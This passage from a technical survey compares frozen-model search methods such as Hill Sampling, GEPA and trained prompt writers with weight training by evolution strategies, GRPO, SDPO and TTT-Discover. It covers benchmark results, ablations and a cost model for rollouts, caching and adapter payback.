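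The number of copies may matter too. An update based on 32 pairs can move the model's billions of weights only along combinations of 32 random directions. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a method that can use far more copies per update. Qiu and colleagues found that a small number can be enough on Countdown, but it may not be enough for a packing record.

ES can improve a model's average answer without making its best answers worse. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used ES to train models of up to 32 billion weights on mathematics questions. This improved both their accuracy on one try and the chance that at least one of many tries was correct. On OlympiadBench, a 7-billion-weight model trained with ES solved 56 questions that the original had failed and failed 15 that the original had solved. A publicly available version trained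 with reinforcement learning gained 33 questions and lost 49.

Those models trained on many questions with right-or-wrong scores and were tested on different questions. Correct answers to competition questions are also much more common than record packings. The Hill Sampling result is therefore evidence about ES only on single optimization problems, under the settings the team tried.

### Random weights or random tokens?

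The version with a learning rate of zero builds on an idea from *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026). Gan and Isola added random noise to the weights of pretrained models and found that some of the copies did noticeably better on a given task. Larger models had a larger share of such copies. A majority vote among the best 50 copies did about as well as PPO and GRPO in most tests.

In the Hill Sampling experiments, noise in the weights helped produce varied programs, but ordinary token sampling from the original model did better. Token sampling had the best maximum score on the minimum overlap problem. On the circles problem, Hill Sampling worked better when its only source of variety was random tokens than when it was random weights. Most noise sizes had only one run each, so their ranking is uncertain.

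The two sets of results are compatible. Gan and Isola select copies that do well on a set of training questions, then combine their answers by majority vote. The vote can correct errors on a mathematics question, but it can't combine 50 packings into a better one.

### Keeping the outputs varied didn't help

An obvious explanation for the lower maximum is that training makes a model's outputs too similar. If the scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.50 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of 1,000 programs would score about 2.63. If training raises the mean to 2.55 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, the best would score only about 2.58.

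Entropy fell in several versions of ES, meaning that the model's token choices became more predictable. The researchers tried three fixes on the minimum overlap problem. Two raised the sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, whenever entropy fell below its starting level. One added 0.05 to the temperature and the other multiplied it by 1.05. Both kept entropy from collapsing, but neither significantly improved the best score. The third fix changed how ES standardizes the scores and didn't prevent the collapse.

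Raising the temperature didn't fix ES's poor results, so low entropy probably wasn't the main problem. The cause is more likely to be the average-score objective, noisy updates or something else about the training. But more random tokens don't guarantee more varied algorithms, so the test doesn't rule out a loss of variety in the ideas.

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result for gradient-based training. Its experiment trained five adapters for Qwen3-8B on minimum overlap, using a method meant to keep the adapters different. Entropy ended at 1.62 bits, compared with 0.67 for the baseline, but the best score was slightly worse. The run had only 384 rollouts, so it shows little about longer training.

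### Additions that didn't beat Hill Sampling

The researchers tested most of the additions on minimum overlap. Each of the following lowered the best score compared with Hill Sampling alone.

| Addition | What it does |
|---|---|
| Several parents | Divides the edits among the K best programs |
| Random or diverse parents | Adds randomly chosen programs, or programs unlike those already chosen, to the K best |
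| Several programs in one prompt | Shows the model the K best programs together |
| Separate populations | Runs 64 searches separately for four steps, then merges them |
| Rewards in context | Keeps earlier programs, responses and rewards in the prompt for four steps |
| Execution output | Adds what the program printed to the next prompt |
| Hill climbing on weights | Keeps a noisy copy of the model if it beats the best score so far |
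| Long-horizon ES | Trains the weights on the score reached after four steps of editing |

Adding ES or automatic temperature increases to Hill Sampling made no significant difference. ES gave no clear gain even though this version scored each noisy copy by the best of eight programs, which suits a search for a record better than an average does.

Hill climbing on weights applies Hill Sampling's rule to the model, so its failure is informative. A good program gives the next edit a better starting point, but a model that has written one good program isn't necessarily more likely to write a better one.

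Minimum overlap favors a simple method because it needs the fewest rounds of improvement of the three problems. An archive has little chance to help if the search rarely gets stuck. The test of rewards in context was also limited because the history restarted every four steps, while Song and colleagues' prompts kept as many attempts as would fit.

### Does the next attempt need the best program?

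Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, tested simple searches on a broader set of tasks, 40 AtCoder heuristic contests. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had 600,000 tokens per problem, including prompt tokens. Their method, FlashEvolve, usually starts a new attempt from the best program and prompts the model for a different algorithm when progress stalls. The scores below are in AtCoder performance points.

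| Search | How it continues | Programs tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Starts afresh every time | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Edits a parent, with other archived programs in the prompt | 27 | 1,402 |
| Sequential refinement | Improves one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| Independent refinement | Improves a program for six turns, then starts afresh | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Usually builds on the best program, with some restarts | 41 | 1,542 |

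These results support Hill Sampling's argument against archives. Archived programs make each prompt longer, so ShinkaEvolve could test far fewer programs. The two methods at the bottom of the table clearly beat both ShinkaEvolve and best-of-N.

These results are less favorable to always editing the incumbent. Independent refinement discards its best program every six turns, yet it did as well as FlashEvolve. Sequential refinement, the closest of these methods to Hill Sampling, scored significantly lower than FlashEvolve. That gap wasn't clear when the searches had access to 50 test cases instead of five. Sequential refinement also differs from Hill Sampling in writing one edit at a time rather than many. Even so, adding occasional restarts seems sensible for contest problems with several plausible algorithms.

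Xu and colleagues also found that the model fully repaired a partly failing program on its next try 52% of the time with detailed error feedback and 36% of the time without it. However, the score of the best program at the end of the search wasn't clearly different between the two conditions.

### TTT-Discover still has the better Erdős bound

The ES results don't show that TTT-Discover's training is useless, because TTT-Discover uses gradient updates and an entropic objective, which work differently from ES. TTT-Discover also used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and reached 0.380876 on minimum overlap, compared with 0.380898 for Hill Sampling.

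That difference of 0.000022 is small compared with earlier progress. According to *Erdős minimum overlap constant*, an online list of known bounds, human mathematicians lowered the bound from 0.382002 in 1996 to 0.380927 in 2016. AI agents had beaten both systems by April, with a bound of 0.380871, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026).

The gap is also weak evidence about the effect of training because so much else differed. Plain sampling from gpt-oss-120b already came close to Hill Sampling's bound, and TTT-Discover with the smaller Qwen3-8B did worse than Hill Sampling. TTT-Discover's programs could run for ten minutes, while the default limits in the Hill Sampling experiments were 5 and 10 seconds.

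On the TriMul kernel, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the average and best scores both stalled when they switched off training, even though the search still reused its earlier programs. But in *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), gradient-based training with ordinary GRPO on GPU kernels worked best after one or two updates, and further training made the results worse. Those runs had 320 rollouts, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600, and lacked both its objective and its reuse of earlier programs.

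A direct test would run Hill Sampling and TTT-Discover with the same model, prompt, time limit and number of outputs. The TriMul kernel would be a good first task, because training made a large difference there and Hill Sampling has not yet been tested on a task where training does.

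## Evolved prompts compared with reinforcement learning on held-out questions

Hill Sampling and TTT-Discover both look for one excellent program. A company that answers customers' questions instead needs a prompt or an adapter that works on new questions. In *GEPA* (2025), Agrawal, Tan and colleagues compared the two on six tasks. Their method, also called GEPA (for Genetic-Pareto), searches for better instructions as OPRO does, but the model that rewrites the instructions also reads a record of what went wrong.

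### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA works on systems in which several model calls each have their own prompt. One call might write a search query, for example, and another might summarize the results. A candidate is a full set of prompts for the system. GEPA starts with one simple candidate and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool.
2. Run it on three training examples. Record what each model call read and wrote, the score, and any text the evaluator can supply, such as an error message.
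3. Give this record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. Run the new candidate on the same three examples, and discard it unless its average score is higher.
5. Run a successful candidate on all the validation examples and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation examples.

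In step 1, GEPA chooses among candidates that are the best at something, even if their average is low. Suppose the pool holds three candidates and there are four validation examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

A scores at least as high as B on every example and higher on the third, so GEPA excludes B. A has the top score on three examples and C on one, so GEPA picks A 75% of the time and C 25%. C solves an example that A fails, so C's prompts may contain a lesson that A's lack.

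On four of the tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best candidate. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) repeated the test with gpt-oss-120b, found little difference between the two rules, and switched to the simpler one. The benefit may depend on the model or the task.

### From one line to a page of instructions

HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The system first searches with the original question, then asks the model for a second query. Here is the prompt for that second query before and after GEPA ran with GPT-4.1 mini. The later version is condensed and paraphrased here.

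```
Before
  Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query.

After
  Write a query for the second step of a multi-step search.
  The first step used the question itself, so aim for what it missed.
  Don't reword the question or repeat what summary_1 already covers.
  Look for a larger or related subject that could fill the gap.
  Example: summary_1 gives the population of a small parish, but the
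  question is about the whole region. Search for the region.
```

The parish example probably comes from a training question. GEPA's instructions to the rewriting model call for niche facts about the task because the model may not have access to them later. Such facts help if similar questions come up again.

A single rewrite of the prompt can produce most of the gain. On PUPA, where the model must get help from an outside model without revealing a user's private details, the first rewrite raised the score from 82.3 to 91.0. Two more rewrites raised it to 94.7.

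### GRPO won only on AIME

Agrawal and colleagues ran the comparison with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Besides HotpotQA and PUPA, the tasks were HoVer (finding every Wikipedia article needed to check a claim), IFBench (following precise rules about the form of an answer) and two sets of mathematics problems. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task. The scores below are for the test questions.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead over GRPO | GEPA's rollouts |
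|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 19.0 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 13.7 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 5.2 | 2,426 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 2.7 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 0.7 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | −6.0 | 1,839 |

According to the paper's summary, GEPA leads GRPO by an average of 6 percentage points and by up to 20. Over 90% of the total lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which use nearly the same search system. On the other four tasks, GEPA leads by an average of 0.7 points. Its lead on LiveBench-Math is less than one question, and GRPO wins on AIME by nine correct answers out of 150, from five tries at each of 30 problems.

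The paper also reports that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and compares the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best prompt with GRPO's whole budget. Comparing whole budgets, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer. GEPA still learned much faster, matching GRPO's best validation score within 1,179 rollouts on every task.

Both methods used the validation examples to choose a final version, which tends to make validation scores higher than test scores. Agrawal and colleagues found that this gap was smaller for evolved instructions than earlier work on prompts would suggest. Harder test questions can also cause part of any gap. With GPT-4.1 mini, PUPA's unoptimized prompt scored 82.3 on validation and 78.6 on the test.

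An evolved prompt can do much worse than the original on unfamiliar questions. The IFBench test uses kinds of rules that are absent from the training and validation examples. A variant of GEPA that also merges prompts from different candidates scored 28.2 on this test, almost nine points below the original prompt. The original was in the candidate pool throughout, so the merged prompt must have done at least as well as the original on the validation examples.

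Unlike adapters, evolved prompts also work with other models. Prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average over the six tasks by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

### Was GRPO trained well enough?

The GRPO runs trained a rank-16 adapter for 500 steps, with four questions per step and 12 rollouts per question. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates and other settings by hand, and checked the validation score every 20 steps to decide when to stop. On a simpler version of HoVer they also trained all the weights, and GEPA's lead was about the same, so the adapter probably doesn't explain GRPO's lower scores.

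GRPO may have had too little training. It gained only one point on HotpotQA, although the right prompt could add 20. The paper says that the runs accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. The model therefore received only 25 updates in all if those are training steps, or about 1,200 if each is a single rollout.

*Learning, Fast and Slow*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, including GEPA's lead author, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output, and on a harder version of HoVer. Each training step used 256 rollouts. By the step used for the CodeIO comparison, training had taken about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times as many as in the GEPA paper. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions.

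| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in turn | 43.7 | 22.9 |

With this much training, reinforcement learning beat GEPA by 11 points on CodeIO and 10 on HoVer-hard. The two papers used different versions of HoVer and different training methods, so the number of rollouts can't explain the whole reversal. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that GEPA learns what it can from a few examples and then levels off, while reinforcement learning starts slowly but keeps improving.

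### Taking turns works better than going first

Starting reinforcement learning with an evolved prompt made no difference to the final result. The model apparently learned from the scores whatever the prompt would have provided. A larger GEPA budget before training didn't help either. On HoVer-hard, *Learning, Fast and Slow* gave GEPA as many rollouts before training as it uses over a full run that alternates between GEPA and reinforcement learning. Accuracy after 300 training steps was 18.5%, compared with 18.7% for the smaller budget.

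Alternating between prompt evolution and weight updates did help. Every six training steps, GEPA uses the current model to update a set of up to eight prompts. The rollouts in each GRPO-style group are spread over these prompts, so the scores compare different prompts as well as different answers. The prompts and weights adapt to each other, and replacing one lowers performance. The resulting model solved 21.2% of the HoVer-hard test problems with its own prompt, but only 17.9% with a prompt evolved for the original model.

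Running GEPA after training takes less compute than alternating between the two. On the same test, it raised the score of a model trained by reinforcement learning alone from 16.4% to 19.3%, more than half the gain from alternating.

Alternating between prompt evolution and reinforcement learning brings a modest gain of two or three points, and with Qwen3-32B the gain was 1.3 points on HoVer-hard. GPT-5.2 wrote the new prompts in at least some of these runs, so the smaller model had help from a stronger one, which it doesn't get from reinforcement learning alone. That help can't fully explain the gain, because an evolved prompt that stayed fixed during training brought no improvement.

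Taking turns had a clearer benefit when the researchers trained the models on a second task, HoVer-hard. A model that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% on HoVer-hard within 40 steps and stayed there, while one that had learned it by taking turns could still learn HoVer-hard almost as well as the original model. The paper links this to smaller changes in the weights, but on mathematics the two methods had changed the weights about equally at the same accuracy, so the cause is unclear.

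*WHALE* (2026) extends the idea from the prompt to the harness, the program that manages the model's calls and tools. On search questions, mathematics and chess puzzles, alternating between harness changes and training beat either one alone by 8 to 24 points. It also beat the method from *Learning, Fast and Slow* by 4 to 13 points. As in that paper, alternating between many short stages worked better than doing one long stage of each.

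### Does the advantage come from the text?

GRPO receives one number for each rollout, whereas GEPA's rewriting model also receives a text explanation. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the explanation lists the documents that the search still has to find. On IFBench it lists the rules that the answer broke, and on PUPA it splits the score into answer quality and leaked information. GEPA's two largest leads are on HotpotQA and HoVer, and the extra information may account for part of those leads, as with TTME's notes.

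MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer in the same experiment, proposes instructions and worked examples, then uses scores to find the best combination, without using explanations of failures. It reached 55.3 on HotpotQA and 47.3 on HoVer, beating GRPO by 12 and 9 points. A large part of GEPA's lead over GRPO on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on written explanations. Across all six tasks, however, MIPROv2 averaged about a point less than GRPO.

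Text feedback can also improve weight updates. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents SDPO, a method that turns feedback into a training signal for each token. Suppose the task is to list the numbers up to n, the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." SDPO gives the same model this feedback and recalculates the probability of each token in its original answer. The tokens that cause n to be included become less likely, while the rest hardly change. Training then moves the model toward these new probabilities, so that it makes the correction without the feedback.

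On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues then averaged the signal into a single number per program, as in GRPO, to test whether the text or the token-level signal was responsible. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so the extra information helped by itself.

SDPO's results also depended on the kind of feedback. After 60 steps, it reached 39.9% with only the output from running the program, 42.6% with only a successful attempt at the same problem, and 48.3% with both. Program output alone did no better than GRPO's final score. The model also has to understand the feedback, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

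The LiveCodeBench experiment used the same problems for training and testing and held back only some of the software tests, so its result doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new questions. On held-out science and tool-use questions, where the only feedback was a successful attempt, SDPO had a smaller lead over GRPO, scoring 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback, all used to update the weights. A critique of each reasoning step did 16.1 points better than GRPO with a right-or-wrong score, and 5.3 points better than showing the reference solution.

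### When both routes get the text

Hübotter and colleagues also compared the two approaches more directly, on individual programming problems that the original model almost never solved in 64 tries. One method kept the feedback from earlier attempts in the prompt, and the other used SDPO to update the weights after each attempt. SDPO reached the same chance of success in about a third as many attempts.

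Keeping experience in the prompt did better in an experiment on sequences of related tasks. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B 21 to 44 tasks in each of four settings: fixing bugs in one code repository, operating a set of apps, taking measurements in ScienceWorld's simulated laboratory, and repairing queries for one database. The model tried each task 16 times before learning from it, and only those attempts counted, so the score measures how much earlier tasks help with a new one.

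The prompt method kept complete records of successful attempts, including the environment's responses, until it reached its text limit. Both weight methods trained a rank-32 adapter. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five task orders.

| Method | Code repository | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
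| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past attempts in the prompt | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Past attempts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

SDPO is the closest match for the prompt method because it can also learn from successful attempts and written feedback, but it scored 22 points lower, slightly below the result with no learning. GRPO did better than SDPO but worse than the weakest of four rules for choosing which attempts to keep in the prompt, which scored 43.5%. The additional information available to SDPO did not make up for the disadvantages of updating the weights here.

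Different things improve scores in the two experiments. In the second, one successful attempt can reveal where a file is or how an app works, and with the prompt method the model can use that fact on the next task. An adapter has to learn the fact from a short sequence of tasks. GRPO did as well as the prompt method in the database setting, which has about twice as many tasks as the others. This is weak evidence that weight updates catch up as experience grows.

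Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that, with past attempts in the prompt, the model spent fewer steps looking up files and documentation but began to submit database queries without running any first. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking. GRPO raised the best prompt method's average by only 2.2 points, which is within the experiment's uncertainty, but it improved the average under all four rules for choosing attempts.

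### Lessons or memorized answers?

A prompt that grows by adding lessons can fill up with details of the training examples. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA in two phases on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second, mostly through lessons named after individual tasks. What GEPA learned in the first phase hurt the agent's performance on later tasks.

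*p1* (2026) reports a different failure, in which GEPA barely improved on the original model. The training questions were a mix of reasoning problems, and the paper argues that no single instruction helped enough of them to guide the search clearly. *p1* instead trains a prompt writer on a few carefully chosen questions, which worked better on those problems. On IFBench, where the questions are more alike, training on all of them worked better.

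Memorization probably matters less when the prompt is used only to help train the model. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts for problems that a model fails during GRPO training, and reports scores 21.5 points higher than plain GRPO on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025. GEPA received feedback on fewer than 300 of the 1,980 hard training problems, and a new prompt also had to help on 300 others. Leaked answers are very unlikely to explain such large gains on separate competitions.

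### Training a model to write prompts

GEPA depends on the rewriting model's ability to turn failures into good instructions. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains that ability with reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-9B receives ten questions, gpt-oss-20b's answers, and whether each answer was correct, then writes a single prompt for all future questions. gpt-oss-20b answers the same ten questions again with that prompt, and its accuracy is the reward for Qwen3.5-9B. GRPO updates a rank-32 adapter on Qwen3.5-9B, while gpt-oss-20b stays frozen.

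The adviser wrote 12,800 candidate prompts during training, and scoring each correctly formatted one took at least ten answers from gpt-oss-20b. Singhal and colleagues trained a separate adviser for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning problems) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). Each adviser then wrote ten prompts, each from a different batch of ten examples. The table shows gpt-oss-20b's average accuracy on test questions, in percent.

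| Who wrote the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (baseline prompt) | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained with RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 |

RLPE also beat GEPA on the first two benchmarks, even though GEPA used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts and a full validation set to pick the best one. On PlanBench, GEPA scored higher, at 50.8%.

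In a second test, every model revised the same ten prompts, which the untrained Qwen3.5-9B had written. On Enigmata, the trained adviser's revisions gained 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0 for Claude Opus 5. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the gains were 4.7, 4.4 and 4.2 points, respectively. Singhal and colleagues present revision as a skill that emerged without specific training, since the adviser had only practiced writing prompts from scratch. But its revised prompts scored about 49.9% on Enigmata and 24.4% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, less than the prompts it wrote from scratch. The adviser may have mostly replaced the weak prompts rather than diagnosed their faults.

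Models that revised their own prompts gained less than 3 points on every benchmark, except for the untrained model on PlanBench, which gained 9 from a low starting score. These results don't necessarily contradict GEPA, which also relies on repeated revision, because GEPA tests every revision and discards those that don't help, while this experiment averaged all of them. The average gain can be near zero even when several revisions help.

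The prompts helped some models much more than others. Those written by the Enigmata adviser raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 12.3 points and GPT-5 nano's by 1.2, but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's by 1.7 and Gemma 4 26B's by 3.4. One possible explanation is that RLPE learned to make gpt-oss-20b reason more. The experiments set that model to low reasoning effort and used benchmarks on which more effort helps a lot, and one of the trained adviser's prompts includes instructions not to guess and to show every step of the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 already had a large reasoning budget, so such instructions would have helped it less. Running gpt-oss-20b at higher effort with the baseline prompt would show how much of RLPE's gain the higher setting alone could match.

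Singhal and colleagues also tested the advisers on JustLogic, a set of logic problems they had not been trained on. gpt-oss-20b scored between 53.0% and 54.4% with the trained advisers' prompts, 50.0% with the untrained adviser's, and 65.5% with GEPA's. GEPA had the advantage of searching on JustLogic itself, whereas each adviser wrote its prompts after seeing ten examples.

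## What each route costs and when training pays for itself

Most comparisons of the two routes give every method the same number of rollouts. The methods can still use very different amounts of compute, because training on a rollout can take as much compute as generating it, and some prompts are many times longer than others.

### A formula for the cost of a run

For every rollout, the model reads a prompt and writes a response, and the evaluator runs the program. On the weight route, the model also trains on the rollout. For a run of n rollouts, the cost is:

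```
total = n × [ r × I  +  w × O  +  e  +  t × (I + O) ]
```

The prompt has I tokens and the response has O. Reading a token costs r, writing one costs w, and training on one costs t. Each evaluation costs e. With a frozen model, t is zero. Using the model to write notes or critiques adds reading and writing costs but no evaluation cost.

Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, charges for these steps separately. In November 2026, its *Models & Pricing* listed gpt-oss-120b at $0.33 per million tokens for reading, $0.84 for writing and $0.737 for training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average prompt of 3,000 tokens and a response of 16,000. At the listed prices, generating a rollout of that length costs 1.4 cents, and training on it costs another 1.4 cents.

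Evaluation costs vary far more. When Xu and colleagues capped each search at $5 of model calls, running all the programs from one search took at most 0.79 hours of processor time, or about 8 cents at $0.10 an hour. At the same rate, running a mathematical program for ten minutes on one core costs 1.7 cents, slightly more than generating the program. A 20-minute test on a GPU would cost 50 cents at $1.50 an hour, the A100 price in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026). When tests are that expensive, the price of training hardly matters, and the cheapest method is usually the one that needs the fewest tests.

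### How a full history grows

Suppose each round adds L tokens to a history that the model rereads every time. The first round reads no past attempts, the second reads L tokens, the third 2L, and round K reads (K − 1)L. The total is:

L × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (K − 1)) = LK(K − 1) / 2

With 50 rounds of 1,000 tokens, the model reads about 1.2 million past tokens to write 50,000 new ones. With 100 rounds, it reads almost 5 million, about four times as many.

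The table shows what different prompts cost over 50 rounds at gpt-oss-120b's prices. Writing the 50,000 tokens costs 4.2 cents in every case.

| What the prompt keeps | Past tokens read | Cost of reading them |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1,225,000 | 40.4 cents |
| Full history, with caching | 1,225,000 | 9.4 cents |
| Last five attempts | 235,000 | 7.8 cents |
| Incumbent only | 49,000 | 1.6 cents |

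With caching, the service stores its calculations for a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text. Tinker charges a fifth of the normal price for cached tokens on this model. This discount cuts the cost of reading prompts by 77% in the example, but that cost still grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

A cache can be reused only up to the first difference between two prompts. OPRO lists its best instructions last, so once the list is full, each new instruction added removes the one at the top, and the rest of the prompt no longer matches the cached version. Adding instructions in the order the model wrote them would preserve the cache, but the best one would not always come last.

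Truncating the history, for example to the last five attempts, makes total token use grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But it can remove useful information, as Song and colleagues found when they kept only three attempts. Keeping only the best attempt so far, as Hill Sampling does, uses the fewest tokens.

The length of the history matters less for models that write long reasoning. If the model writes 16,000 tokens per attempt and only the 1,000-token program enters the history, generating 50 attempts costs 67 cents. Reading the full history costs less than that, even without caching.

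### What an adapter saves

Reading or writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. In gpt-oss-120b, only about 5 billion of the 117 billion weights are active for each token.

Training all the weights takes about six operations per weight for each token, the standard estimate that *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* uses. The forward pass, which recalculates the token probabilities, takes two. The backward pass takes the other four, about two to calculate how to change each weight matrix and two to carry the error signal back to earlier layers.

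An adapter leaves the large matrices frozen, so the computer doesn't have to calculate changes for them. The error signal still has to pass through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Training therefore takes about four operations per weight for each token instead of six. Generating the token takes another two, so the total falls from eight to six. That is only 25% less computation, but the reduction in memory use is much larger.

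### TTT-Discover's bill

TTT-Discover's 25,600 rollouts of about 19,000 tokens each total about 486 million tokens. Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the cost at around $500 on Tinker, or about $1 per million tokens. The run would cost more at the November list prices.

| Step | Tokens (millions) | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 76.8 | $0.33 | $25 |
| Writing responses | 409.6 | $0.84 | $344 |
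| Training | 486.4 | $0.737 | $358 |
| Total | | | $728 |

This assumes that Tinker charges for training on the prompt as well as the response. Caching the prompt shared by the 64 rollouts in each group would save about $20. Computing the penalty for drifting from the original model takes another forward pass, which could add about $160 at the reading price. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports price cuts, so it isn't clear why the total is higher than the January estimate.

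The table also leaves out the cost of evaluation. If every program used one core for ten minutes, the run would need about 4,270 core-hours, or $427 at $0.10 per core-hour. On the mathematical problems, evaluation could therefore cost more than either generation or training.

Without training, the same rollouts would cost $369. If evaluation cost little, a frozen-model search could therefore generate about 50,000 rollouts for the price of TTT-Discover's 25,600. More rollouts probably wouldn't have closed the gap on the TriMul kernel, where the search without training had stalled. On the minimum overlap problem, where plain sampling came within 0.00003 of TTT-Discover, a comparison at equal cost would be closer than the published one.

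### When an adapter pays for itself

An adapter that works on many problems can recover its training cost. Let T be the cost of training it, p the cost per problem of a prompt loop with a frozen model, and a the cost per problem of the trained model. After M problems, the prompt loop has cost Mp and the trained model T + Ma. The two are equal when:

M = T / (p − a)

Suppose an adapter costs $500 to train. The prompt loop needs eight attempts per problem at $0.25 each, so p is $2.00, while the trained model needs one attempt, so a is $0.25. The adapter saves $1.75 per problem and pays for itself after 286 problems. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula to determine when it is worth paying for a stronger model's demonstrations, which a cheaper model can then follow.

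The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | T | p | a | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $500 | $2.00 | $0.25 | 286 |
| Training costs as much as the repriced TTT-Discover run | $728 | $2.00 | $0.25 | 416 |
| The prompt loop becomes half as expensive | $500 | $1.00 | $0.25 | 667 |
| The trained model fails on 40% of problems, which go to the prompt loop | $500 | $2.00 | $1.05 | 527 |

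In the last row, a is 25 cents for the attempt plus a 40% chance of paying $2.00 for the loop. This arrangement works because an evaluator detects the failures. If the trained model fails too often, p − a becomes zero or negative and training never pays off.

The saving is much smaller when both methods need only one attempt and the adapter just replaces a long prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that its most expensive prompt search cost less than $10. Suppose the search adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, and a $500 adapter gives equally good answers without them. At gpt-oss-120b's price for input tokens, the adapter saves 0.033 cents per question. Recovering the extra $490 takes about 1.5 million questions, or 7.4 million if the service caches the prompt.

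Long prompts can also cancel savings within the prompt route. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) searches for prompts with a cheap model, then uses them with a more expensive one. The cheaper search saves money once, but a longer prompt adds to the cost of every later question. The paper concludes that this added cost matters mainly when there are many questions and searching with the expensive model would have cost little anyway.

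If the user deletes an adapter after one problem (M = 1), training saves money only if the prompt loop would have cost at least T more on that problem. This applies to TTT-Discover, so its training is justified only if it finds a better solution or reaches the same solution for less total money. ThetaEvolve's small model also did better on other mathematical problems after training on the circles, so reusing it could more plausibly recover the training cost.

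### Program search with equal token budgets

Xu and colleagues gave each search a budget of 600,000 tokens per problem. The budget includes reasoning tokens and covers every call, whether the call writes a program, takes notes or checks an idea for novelty. They also recorded how many tokens a search had used when it produced each program, so one run shows the results at every smaller budget. None of the searches trains the model.

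Besides the five searches described earlier, they tested OpenEvolve, AIDE and AB-MCTS. AIDE builds a tree of programs and extends the best one. AB-MCTS chooses at each step whether to start a new program or improve an existing one. On the 40 AtCoder contests, OpenEvolve scored about 200 points below both FlashEvolve and independent refinement. AB-MCTS didn't improve on independent refinement.

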